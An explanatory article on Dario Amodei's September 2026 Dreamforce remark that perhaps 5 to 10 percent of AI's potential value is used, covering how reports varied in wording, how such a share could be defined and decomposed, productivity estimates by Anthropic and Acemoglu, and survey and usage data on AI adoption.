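# Dario Amodei's claim that only 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value is being used

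## What Amodei said at Dreamforce, and how it was reported

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 15 September 2026, at Dreamforce, a software conference in San Francisco, he estimated that the world uses perhaps 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value, meaning the benefit that today's AI systems could bring if everyone who could gain from them used them well. Three days earlier, he had published a long essay urging the industry to slow AI development (Kelly, 2026, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*).

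Dreamforce is the annual conference of Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) software that businesses use to keep track of their customers and their dealings with them. Moscone Center's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026*, a page on the venue's website, gives the dates as 15 to 17 September. More than 43,000 people attended, and about 12,000 of them heard the keynote by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026). Marc Benioff, Salesforce's co-founder, chair and chief executive, shared the stage that day with Huang, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Albertson (2026) noted in *AI progress and responsibility* that the appearances by Amodei and Huang served to promote new Salesforce products.

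The product in Amodei's case was Claudeforce, a partnership that lets Claude work with the data companies keep in Salesforce. Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2026 Media Resources* (2026) lists the two firms' announcement of it on 26 August. Salesforce advertised the conversation as a chance to hear both men's vision for the partnership, but Kelly reported that Amodei's recent comments on the speed of AI development dominated the discussion instead.

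Salesforce Ventures' *DF25 Guide* (2025) lists another conversation between Amodei and Benioff at the previous Dreamforce, on 15 October 2025, so footage of the two could be from either year.

### The conversation

The fullest record of the questions is a German-language interview in the Swiss trade magazine Netzwoche, *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Anthropic-CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). It begins with Benioff asking how Amodei judges the present state of the AI industry. Amodei answered with an analogy about the head of a car company who hears that a competitor has had a safety failure, perhaps with its brakes, and is tempted to announce that the competitor's cars are unsafe and his own are safe. Amodei thought it more responsible for that person to review his own company's record first, and then work out standards with the rest of the industry. An international step would follow. He said this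 was essentially the plan of his essay.

Benioff then asked Amodei what had surprised him. ABC7 San Francisco quoted the question as "What is your biggest shock about where we are now?" In Netzwoche's German version, Benioff asks what has surprised Amodei most in the past ten years. These may well be parts of one longer question, since the Spanish reports also have Amodei comparing the present with what he expected a decade ago.

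ABC7 San Francisco quoted his answer as "the pace of the progress, not just of the technology" but of its economic side too. NoticiasNet's *El CEO de Anthropic advirtió sobre la velocidad del avance* (2026), an article on an Argentine news site, reports more of what he said about this. Amodei had worked on scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities grow with more data and computing power. He and his colleagues had used those laws to predict how capable the models would become, but he said they had not gauged how quickly the models would become central to everything going on in the world.

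According to NoticiasNet, Amodei said that AI had entered products and economic activity faster than he once expected. Comparing the technology with how far it had spread, he estimated that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its potential value was being used. He added that the users who know what AI systems can do are still few compared with all those who could benefit, and that generative tools and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) have ample room to spread around the world.

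Amodei was talking about what economists call diffusion, the spread of a technology through the people, firms and tasks that could use it. Diffusion is separate from invention and happens at several levels. For example, an accounting firm may pay for an AI system that half its staff never open. The other half may use it to draft e-mails but not to check ledgers, although it could do both. The technology has then reached the firm and some of its staff, but few of its tasks.

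Amodei was surprised by how fast AI had spread through the economy, but he also thought it had spread very little. Both can be true, because a technology can spread quickly and still be at a low level of use. If its use doubles every year, it goes from 1 percent of its potential to 8 percent in three years, which is very fast by the standards of most technologies but leaves 92 percent unused.

### The wording of the estimate

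The best version of the remark is NoticiasNet's, which quotes it as one long sentence. The quotation is in Spanish, so English versions made from it, including those here, are translations of a translation. It puts the share at "quizá solo entre el 5% y el 10% de su valor potencial", or perhaps only between 5 and 10 percent of its potential value. Two earlier clauses change what the number means. Amodei first asks his listener to suppose that AI development were frozen in its present state, then adds as an aside that this is not happening, because the technology will keep improving.

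The supposition may be called the frozen-technology condition. It fixes the potential benefit against which the actual benefit is measured. If people now get 8 units of benefit from systems that could yield 100, they realise 8 percent. If next year's systems could yield 200 and people get 16, the share is still 8 percent, though the benefit has doubled. If they still get 8, the share falls to 4 percent, though they are no worse off. If the percentage counted future improvements, its base would therefore change with every new model. With the technology frozen, it is a percentage of what the systems of September 2026 could do for people.

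The Spanish text has "incluso si" (*even if*) rather than a plain *if*. Amodei was granting the assumption that makes the gap look smallest. He was arguing that if every AI company stopped work on new models that afternoon, most of the benefit of the existing ones would still be unrealized. In the aside, he withdraws the assumption, since he expects the models to improve and their potential to grow as a result.

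Netzwoche's German translation is faithful where one can check it against the English. ABC7 San Francisco and Kelly gave almost identical quotations of Amodei's appeal to the industry to improve its practices, recommit to transparency and invest more in safety. Netzwoche's version follows theirs closely, though it turns the spoken fragments into tidy sentences. It also matches the English opening of the answer about surprise. The byline credits an AI tool, "Netz-KI Bot", alongside the journalist Marc Landis, so the exact phrasing still calls for some caution.

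NoticiasNet's Spanish seems looser. The English has a short phrase about the pace of progress on the economic side, while the Spanish has a full sentence about systems entering "productos y actividades económicas" faster than Amodei had expected a decade earlier. The writer either translated something he said a moment later or expanded on what he said, so relying on any single word would be a mistake.

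Still, "perhaps" and the frozen-technology condition are probably Amodei's own. Writers who condense a speaker's words tend to drop hedges and conditions and have little reason to invent them, especially an awkward aside in the middle of a sentence. The condition also has some support from outside Argentina. In Netzwoche's summary of the interview, Amodei explains why companies have so far hardly exhausted the potential of *today's* models ("heutiger Modelle"), which is the same restriction.

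The recording of the main keynote, which Salesforce offers on demand on its streaming service, Salesforce+, could settle the matter. Salesforce lists Amodei among the speakers. No English transcript of the passage has been found.

### How the reports differ

Most readers will have seen a shorter version of the claim, that we only use between 5 and 10 percent of AI's potential value. It omits both the "perhaps" and the condition. This version appears in the opening paragraph of the same NoticiasNet article that has the full quotation, two paragraphs above it. The photo caption is shorter still and uses "less than 10%" and "potential" instead of "potential value".

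Two other Argentine sites, ANR and El Cordillerano, ran the same story on 16 September, both under the title *El CEO de Anthropic advirtió sobre la velocidad del avance* (2026). Their headline, summary and caption match NoticiasNet's, so the three count as one source.

Bloomberg also covered the conversation, on 15 September, in an article about both chief executives' view that companies need more help using AI. *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026), published by RT en Español, the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, credits Bloomberg for the figure. The RT article is useful mainly for pointing to Bloomberg's, but it also shows how the wording of the claim can change, since its headline uses "capabilities" and its first sentence uses "potential".

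| Where the wording appears | What people use little of | Figure | "Perhaps" | Frozen-technology condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoticiasNet, direct quotation | AI's potential value | 5–10% | Yes | Yes |
| NoticiasNet, opening paragraph | AI's potential value | 5–10% | No | No |
| NoticiasNet, photo caption | AI's potential | Less than 10% | No | No |
| RT en Español, headline | AI's capabilities | None | No | No |
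| RT en Español, first sentence | AI's potential | 5–10% | No | No |
| Netzwoche, summary | The potential of today's models | "Hardly" | No | In part |

The claim that people use only 5 to 10 percent of AI's *capabilities* is different from Amodei's claim about its value, and his quoted words don't support it. A capability is something a system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a fault in a program, while value is the benefit that comes from doing it. A shopkeeper who uses an AI system only for the accounts may leave nearly all of its capabilities unused and still get most of the value it could have for the shop. An office may try everything the system can do and gain little, because nobody has changed how the work is organised. "Potential" by itself could mean either capabilities or value, but the direct quotation has "valor potencial" ("potential value"), so value is the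 better reading.

A smaller difference between the reports is whose use of AI they describe. The Spanish quotation says "we", and its next sentence is about users in general. Netzwoche's summary refers to companies, as does Bloomberg's article, which was about business adoption. The quotation doesn't limit the estimate to companies, though Amodei may have had mostly them in mind, since the conference was for business customers. An estimate for companies alone could be higher or lower than one for everybody.

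Much of the other coverage was about the argument over speed and safety. *Hora de frear?* (Garcia, 2026) has a headline about Amodei and Huang disagreeing over the future of AI on the same stage, and LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) presents the event as the industry's refusal to slow down. ABC7 San Francisco quoted the start of the answer that seems to have included the percentage, but left the percentage out. As a result, there is little written record of the remark in its original language, even though Amodei made it before thousands of people.

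### Where the number came from

In these reports, Amodei gives no source or method for the figure, such as a survey, usage data or a calculation. Anthropic can see a good deal of how its customers use Claude, and this may have shaped his impression, but he did not cite it.

The closest thing to a reason is the statement that few people understand what AI can do compared with the number who could benefit from it. This makes a low percentage plausible, but it doesn't establish 5 to 10 percent, because it is about the number of people and the estimate is about value. The true figure may be well above 10 percent if the people who understand AI well are also those with the most to gain from it, or below 5 percent if most of them use it only for minor tasks.

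Amodei seems to have meant the estimate loosely. He qualified it with "perhaps" and gave a range of round numbers whose upper end is twice its lower end. He was speaking in a live conversation, answering a question about what had surprised him, and used the number to convey that AI has a long way to spread. As evidence, it carries the weight of an informed guess by the head of a leading AI company.

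## What the percentage would measure

Amodei's estimate compares AI's potential value with its realised value, the benefit that people and organisations get from it now. The realised share, which Amodei put at 5 to 10 percent, is the ratio between them:

realised share = realised value ÷ potential value

Researchers can at least sample the benefit people get from AI now. The potential benefit is harder to measure because nobody can observe a world in which everyone already uses AI well.

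### What the figure is easily mistaken for

*CEO de Anthropic aseguró que solo se usa el 10% del potencial* (Neira, 2026), an article on the news site Infobae, quotes the remark with its "perhaps" and its condition. But the headline gives only the upper end of the range, and the subheading refers to "capacidades disponibles" (available capabilities). Someone who read only those two lines could think the figure meant the share of AI's abilities that anyone has tried.

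Nobody has a full list of those abilities, but economists have something close for paid work in their lists of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in theory do ("theoretical exposure") with the share that Anthropic sees people doing with Claude ("observed exposure"). Dividing observed by theoretical exposure would give a rough share of abilities in use. This share could be close to 100 percent even if the realised share was tiny. For example, if some estate agents draft leases with Claude, that task can count as observed even though most of their colleagues still do it by hand.

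The figure depends on both how many people use AI and how much of its potential they use. If 60 percent of people use AI for a tenth of what it could do for them, about 6 percent of its potential value is being used.

The frozen-technology condition excludes gains from future AI, so a third mistake is to read the figure as today's benefit divided by everything that future AI will bring. Large forecasts make this mistake easy to make. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, cites Goldman Sachs's prediction that AI will add 7 percent, or $7 trillion, to global GDP over ten years, and a McKinsey estimate of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion annually. Such forecasts are about how much AI will add by some future date. Dividing this year's benefits by one of them gives a small percentage, but not the one Amodei meant.

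### Reach, depth and gain per use

For people to get the full benefit of today's AI, they have to use it at all, use it for the work it suits, and use it well. The realised share is the product of how far each of these has gone:

realised share = reach × depth × gain per use

Reach is the fraction of potential users who use AI at all. Depth is the fraction of those users' suitable work, weighted by its value, that they use AI for. Gain per use is the fraction of the attainable benefit they get when they use it. If a skilled user could save two hours on a report and an ordinary user saves one, the ordinary user's gain per use is 0.5.

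In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each person could gain $1,000 a year from today's AI, so the potential value is $1 million a year. Half the residents use AI, and together they could gain $500,000. They use it for 30 percent of the suitable work, which could bring them $150,000, and they get half of that, or $75,000. The realised share is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent.

Very different towns can have the same realised share, and they need different remedies:

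| Invented town | Reach | Depth | Gain per use | Realised share | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people use AI for some of their work, moderately well | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5% | More uses for people who already have it |
| A few experts use it for nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 7.5% | Lower prices, wider access |
| Everyone uses it, but only for e-mails | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 7.5% | Connecting AI to records and software at work |
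| Everyone uses it for most things, with poor results | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 7.5% | Training, or reorganising the work |

If everyone else in the first town used AI the way the present users do, the share would rise to only 15 percent. If the present users instead applied it to all their suitable work, the share would reach 25 percent, even though half the town still didn't use AI.

A share of 5 to 10 percent also doesn't require any one factor to be very low. Three factors of 0.4 multiply to 6.4 percent, so Amodei's estimate could be right even if every factor were already two fifths of the way to its maximum.

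The product is exact only if reach weights each potential user by how much they could gain from AI. Suppose the half of the town using AI could gain twice as much per person as the other half. The users then account for two thirds of the potential value, and the realised share is 10 percent instead of 7.5. Surveys usually count everyone equally, so a calculation based on them will be too low if the people with the most to gain adopted AI first.

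Weighting tasks by the time they take also matters when measuring depth. The January *Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude was used for only two of the nine data entry tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of a data entry worker's day. Claude was used for half of microbiologists' tasks, but not for the hands-on laboratory research that takes them the most time. Counting tasks would make the microbiologists look like the heavier users.

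The factors also do not move independently. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) presents evidence that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. Many new beginners would therefore raise reach but lower the averages for the other two factors, so doubling the number of users would at first less than double the realised share.

### What counts as value

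The formula works for any kind of value, and Amodei didn't specify one. Revenue is the easiest to look up, but an AI company's revenue measures what customers pay rather than the benefit they get. If a $20 subscription saves someone $200 worth of time, the revenue is a tenth of the benefit. Revenue also includes subscriptions that people have forgotten to cancel.

Cost savings are closer to what a business customer has in mind, but they also leave out many of the benefits. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who were not representative of the population, 27 percent reported savings on services they would otherwise have had to buy. Far more reported gains in the speed (86 percent), scope (82 percent) or quality (69 percent) of their work.

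Economists usually prefer to measure output, often as labour productivity, which is economic output per hour worked. This includes cheaper production and extra production but leaves out most personal use of AI. According to the same report, personal use made up around 35 percent of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under half at weekends, and the most common results were explanations and recommendations. Someone who uses AI to understand a letter from the hospital is better off, but GDP doesn't change. GDP may even fall, for instance when someone drafts a simple contract with AI instead of paying a lawyer.

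The percentage could also measure either gross benefit or benefit net of costs and harm. Suppose today's AI could bring benefits worth 100, at a cost of 10 in computing power and time spent checking its work. People now get benefits worth 8, but lose 3 to costs and mistakes. The gross share is 8 percent and the net share is 5 ÷ 90, or about 5.6 percent. Some harm falls on people other than the user. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value.

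Some private benefits also cancel out. A job applicant who polishes a letter with AI may gain an edge over the others, but the edge disappears once everyone does it. Adding up what each person could gain alone would therefore overstate the potential value to the group.

### Estimating the potential of existing models

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, comes close to estimating potential value under Amodei's condition. They calculated how much American labour productivity would rise if the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years and the technology never improved.

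The study used 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long the task would have taken a competent professional with the right knowledge and tools but no AI. It also estimated how long the user had spent on the task with Claude, including reading the answers and thinking up questions. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The estimated time savings were only 20 percent for checking diagnostic images but about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

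Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Claude also estimated how workers divide their time among those tasks. Programmers, for example, spend 23 percent of theirs writing and maintaining code. To get from tasks to the whole economy, the study relied on Hulten's theorem, by which a small improvement in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. In simplified form:

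total gain = sum over all tasks of (share of the wage bill × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

An 80 percent time saving makes a task five times as fast, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. A task that accounts for 1 percent of wages would therefore add about 1.6 percent to productivity. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample added nothing to the estimate.

The result was that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year for ten years, enough to double the growth rate the United States has had since 2019. Total factor productivity, which measures the output from a given amount of labour and capital, would grow by an extra 1.1 percent a year. Software developers accounted for 19 percent of the labour productivity gain. Restaurants, construction and retail contributed little, mostly because few of their tasks appeared in the data.

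The ten years affect only how quickly the gain arrives. Potential value is the total gain, which is nearly 20 percent more output per hour once everyone has adopted the technology. AI would produce roughly that gain if it made a ninth of the country's paid work five times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

The calculation estimates what the country would gain if everyone in a given job used AI for the same tasks, and with the same skill, as people who already use Claude. It therefore sets reach to 1 but takes the range of uses and the gain per use from these current users. The full potential would be larger, because current users could improve and haven't tried every use. Anthropic also left out scientific discovery and the reorganisation of firms, although it noted that the largest gains from earlier technologies came from reorganising production.

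Other limits suggest the estimate is too high. It can't account for the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after a conversation ends. People also tend to give Claude tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic acknowledged that controlled trials had typically found smaller savings, perhaps partly because they tested earlier models. It listed savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, along with some negative results.

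Tamkin and McCrory tested how well Claude estimates the length of tasks, using 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. That is a respectable result given that Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task. But the correlation would be the same if Claude had doubled every estimate, so it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low overall. The test also didn't measure how much time AI saves on these tasks.

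*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from the AI evaluator METR, has since applied the same ratio of times to coding agents. It calculates the ratio for each person's day instead of each conversation, which should include more of the work that people spread over several sessions.

### How far the estimate moves

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations from the previous November and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. The headline figure was again 1.8 percentage points a year, but it changed a great deal with the assumptions:

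| Assumption | Extra labour productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Time savings discounted for Claude's failures | 1.0–1.2 |
| Slow tasks hold back fast ones | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both of these corrections | 0.6–0.8 |
| Workers can shift towards the faster tasks | 2.2–2.6 |
| Original method, with very rare tasks included | About 5 |

To allow for failures, Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's estimated success rate. On Claude.ai, the success rate was about 70 percent for tasks that need less than a high school education and 66 percent for college-level ones.

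The correction for slow tasks accounts for bottlenecks. If a teacher spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week preparing lessons and AI cuts that to 2, the same week's teaching takes 32 hours, so output per hour rises by 25 percent. The original method would put the gain at about 50 percent, because it assumes that extra lesson preparation can partly make up for time in the classroom. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. It is 1 in the original method and 0.5 in Anthropic's bottleneck case, where the formula gives the same 25 percent as counting the hours saved.

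The highest figure, roughly 5 points, comes from a footnote. A larger sample contains more rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide how often a task must occur before it counts. It chose a minimum of 200 conversations in a million because this reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't independently confirm that estimate. Lowering the minimum to 15 gives the 5-point figure. That seems too generous, since it treats a handful of conversations as proof that everyone in an occupation could speed up the task, but ignoring all rare tasks is too strict.

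Estimates of around 1 percentage point a year look the most credible for an economy organised as it is now, because failures and bottlenecks are both real. These estimates are based on the models of autumn 2025. Better models were available when Amodei spoke, so the potential was probably higher, but Anthropic's June report gave no new figure for the whole economy.

Amodei's percentage depends heavily on which estimate of AI's potential value is used. The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest, so a benefit equal to 5 percent of the highest would be about 40 percent of the lowest.

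### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu used a version of the same theorem and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic's original figure for the same period is about 11 percent, roughly 17 times as much. In the paper's first version, Acemoglu's figure was 0.71 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He also estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, as MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports.

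Acemoglu estimated in a Fortune column (2024) that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6 percent of tasks in the American economy within ten years. Studies of generative AI tools had found an average productivity gain of about 14 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 0.66 percent.

Anthropic's and Acemoglu's estimates differ mostly in how much AI helps with a task it can do, and less in how many tasks it can do. Anthropic's result corresponds to about 11 percent of paid work, which is 2.4 times Acemoglu's share of tasks. The remaining difference, a factor of about seven, comes from the size of the gain on each task. If AI improved that 11 percent of work by only 14 percent, Acemoglu's figure, total factor productivity would rise by about 1.6 percent over the decade.

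The two estimates also assume different levels of adoption. Acemoglu forecast AI's effects within a decade, so slow adoption lowers his estimate, while Anthropic assumed universal adoption. Acemoglu's number is therefore a poor measure of potential value, because it already excludes some of the potential that goes unused.

Acemoglu argued that even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, whereas many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Anthropic's January data give this argument little support. Claude sped up work on college-level prompts about twelvefold, compared with ninefold for high-school-level ones, and its success rate was only slightly lower on harder requests. But users chose these tasks themselves and may have left out the ones they expected Claude to fail.

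Acemoglu's 14 percent also came from studies of tools that existed by 2024. His calculation covered only savings on tasks that people already do, although his model allows for other effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes four ways AI could affect productivity in the model, including by complementing human work in new ways.

The potential of the systems Amodei was describing is therefore probably well above Acemoglu's figure, though it may be below Anthropic's first estimate. If that first estimate is right, using 5 to 10 percent of the potential would mean that AI has so far raised American output per hour by about 1 to 2 percent. If the lowest of the January estimates is right, the rise would be 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

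## How widely and how deeply AI is used

Researchers have several good measures of how many people use AI at all, but weaker measures of how much of their suitable work those people use it for. Published estimates of the share of people who use AI range from under 20 percent to over 60 percent, depending mostly on whom the researchers ask and what they count as use.

### Firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said they had, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The news site TechInformed, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis,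 reported that the share using AI was just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

The European Union's figure is similar. Its official data portal, data.europa.eu, puts AI use among businesses at 20 percent in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, produces this figure by counting firms with ten or more employees that use at least one AI technology. National rates ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Only 11.8 percent of firms used AI for its most common purpose, analysing written language.

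The American survey also includes firms with fewer than ten employees, and small firms use AI less. If Eurostat included them, its figure would probably fall below the American one.

A count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment.

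### People

The best American evidence on individuals comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. It defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. It asks people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and asks everyone about use outside work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 45 percent of workers said they used it for their job, and 62 percent of adults said they used it at work or elsewhere. In August 2024 the shares were 33 percent of workers and 45 percent of adults, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the paper, which has the same title.

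Respondents come from an online panel, so they may be more at ease with computers than the average American. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match the population, and their figures for ChatGPT agree closely with those of a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. But people may not notice the AI inside other software, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

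The most useful worldwide estimate is Microsoft's, which is based on usage data rather than a questionnaire. The company extrapolates from anonymised data on its own platforms to each country's population aged 15 to 64, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of this age group used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1 percent. The average was 27.5 percent in developed countries and 15.4 percent in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

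Microsoft's figure for the United States is 31.3 percent, half the American survey's figure. The survey question has no time limit, so someone who last used ChatGPT months ago can still answer yes, whereas Microsoft counts use within a single period. Microsoft also covers only selected websites and apps and leaves out AI features in other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Coverage is especially thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The share of Americans who use AI regularly is probably between the two figures, and Microsoft's global figure is probably too low as well.

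### Any use and use in production

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements would have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

The change in wording had a large effect. About 9 percent of firms used AI in the middle of 2025 under the old wording, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Under the new wording, the figure was about 18 percent at the end of the year. Dror Poleg, who charts the series on his website, marks a break at the change and warns against reading the jump as pure growth. Some of it was growth, because *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old measure rose by 68 percent in the year to September. At that pace,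 the figure would have risen from 9 percent in June to nearly 12 percent in December, and the new question would account for the remaining 6 points or so.

Allen gives about 41 percent of workers for November 2025, against 18 percent of firms at the end of the year, a gap that wording doesn't explain. Weighting firms by their number of employees closes much of it, since firms that reported using AI had 32 percent of all employees. But not all of those employees use AI, so at least 9 percent of all workers must use it at firms that reported no use. (This assumes that the two surveys cover the same workforce, which is only roughly true.) The person who answers for a company may not know which AI tools colleagues use, or may count only those the company pays for.

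For estimating how much of AI's potential value is being realised, workers' answers are a better guide than firms' answers to how widely AI is used, because a worker who saves an hour with a free chatbot benefits even if their employer doesn't know. The old Census question came closer to measuring how deeply firms use AI, because it identified those that had brought it into their main business.

Even firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. The Census working paper found that 57 percent of them used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing, TechInformed reported. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, nearly 65 percent limited it to one to three types of task.

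### The tasks people bring to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. The company takes a sample of conversations, and Claude matches each one to an occupational task in the O*NET database, such as "modifying software to correct errors". Researchers see the totals but not the conversations. The latest edition, from June 2026, draws on continuous sampling instead of a single week and also classifies what people take away from a conversation. Explanations made up 17 percent of these results, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. The most recent figures on how use is spread across tasks and countries are in the March edition, which covers one week in February.

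People used Claude.ai for more than 3,000 different work tasks in November 2025. Across all its samples, Anthropic calculated that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in its earlier work. That figure barely changed in February, when almost every task in the new sample had already appeared in an older one. Users may have already found most of the kinds of work they are likely to try with Claude's current products.

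Use is concentrated in certain tasks, though less than before. According to Anthropic, the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, down from 24 percent in November, partly because programmers moved some of their work to the API. The top ten tasks made up 33 percent of API traffic. Computing and mathematical tasks still made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations, although only 4 percent of American employees work in such occupations.

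Across countries, use has become slightly more concentrated. The top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of use per head, up from 45 percent. This measure treats every country as if it had the same population. Within the United States, use has become less concentrated. The top five states' share, measured the same way, fell from 30 to 24 percent between August and February.

None of these figures measures depth, because a task can appear in the records when only a few people in an occupation use Claude for it. Even a good match between a conversation and a task can mislead. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation that matches the task of delivering a lecture, but it is unclear whether the teacher then spends any less time lecturing.

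### What AI could do and what people do with it

In its 2026 work on labour-market effects, Anthropic compared occupations' theoretical exposure to AI with their observed exposure. The theoretical scores come from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

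To calculate observed exposure, Anthropic counts a task that AI could theoretically do as covered once it sees enough work-related use of Claude for that task. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by how much of the working day each takes up.

In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. In office and administrative occupations, theoretical exposure is 90 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers reach 67 percent. Thirty percent of American workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

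Dividing 33 by 94 suggests that people in computing already use AI for about 35 percent of what it could do for them. As an estimate of depth, this has errors in both directions. It leaves out every AI system except Claude and gives only half weight to work that people do with Claude's help, which makes it too low. Programmers who did every task together with Claude would still score no more than 50 percent. However, a task counts as covered for everyone in the occupation once enough people do it with Claude, which makes the estimate too high. The theoretical scores are also based on the language models of early 2023. Today's models could help with more, so the unused part is larger.

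The survey by Bick and colleagues shows how large the second error can be. It found that 81 percent of computer programmers use generative AI at work, which fits their high observed exposure. Only 27 percent of data entry keyers do, although Anthropic's records cover 67 percent of their work. Some companies probably feed their documents to Claude without involving a clerk, while most clerks elsewhere still enter the data themselves.

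Bick and colleagues also used Eloundou's scores to predict the share of people in each occupation who would use AI. The scores explained about half of the variation between occupations. The predicted share for medical secretaries was 61 percent, but the actual share was 17 percent. For people who repair computers and office machines, the prediction was 36 percent and the actual share was 76 percent. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because some occupations in the study had as few as 20 respondents, and a percentage based on 20 people can easily be off by 20 points.

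### What one company's records leave out

The most serious gap in Anthropic's records is that they cover only people who use Claude. Someone who has never tried AI and someone who uses ChatGPT all day are both missing from them. Claude's users are also an unusual group. In Anthropic's spring survey, roughly 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics and only 12 percent were women. The survey left out infrequent users, so it doesn't fully represent Claude's users either.

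Other companies' records don't fill the gap. Bick and colleagues compared their own results with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. One reason is that the software that sorts conversations usually doesn't know the user's occupation. It may put a lawyer's request to polish a contract and a scientist's request to polish a grant application under the same task, "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to that task, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list it.

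This makes AI use look narrower than it is. In the chat records, the top ten tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use, compared with 22 percent in the survey. (These figures are higher than Anthropic's own because Bick and colleagues group the work into broader activities.)

Agents also make AI use harder to measure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits one piece of work into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how much of a programmer's work the agent has done. Respondents to Anthropic's survey also said that AI could do a larger share of their work than the company's records suggested. This may be partly because people who answer such a survey use AI more than their colleagues do.

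### How much of their work users give to AI

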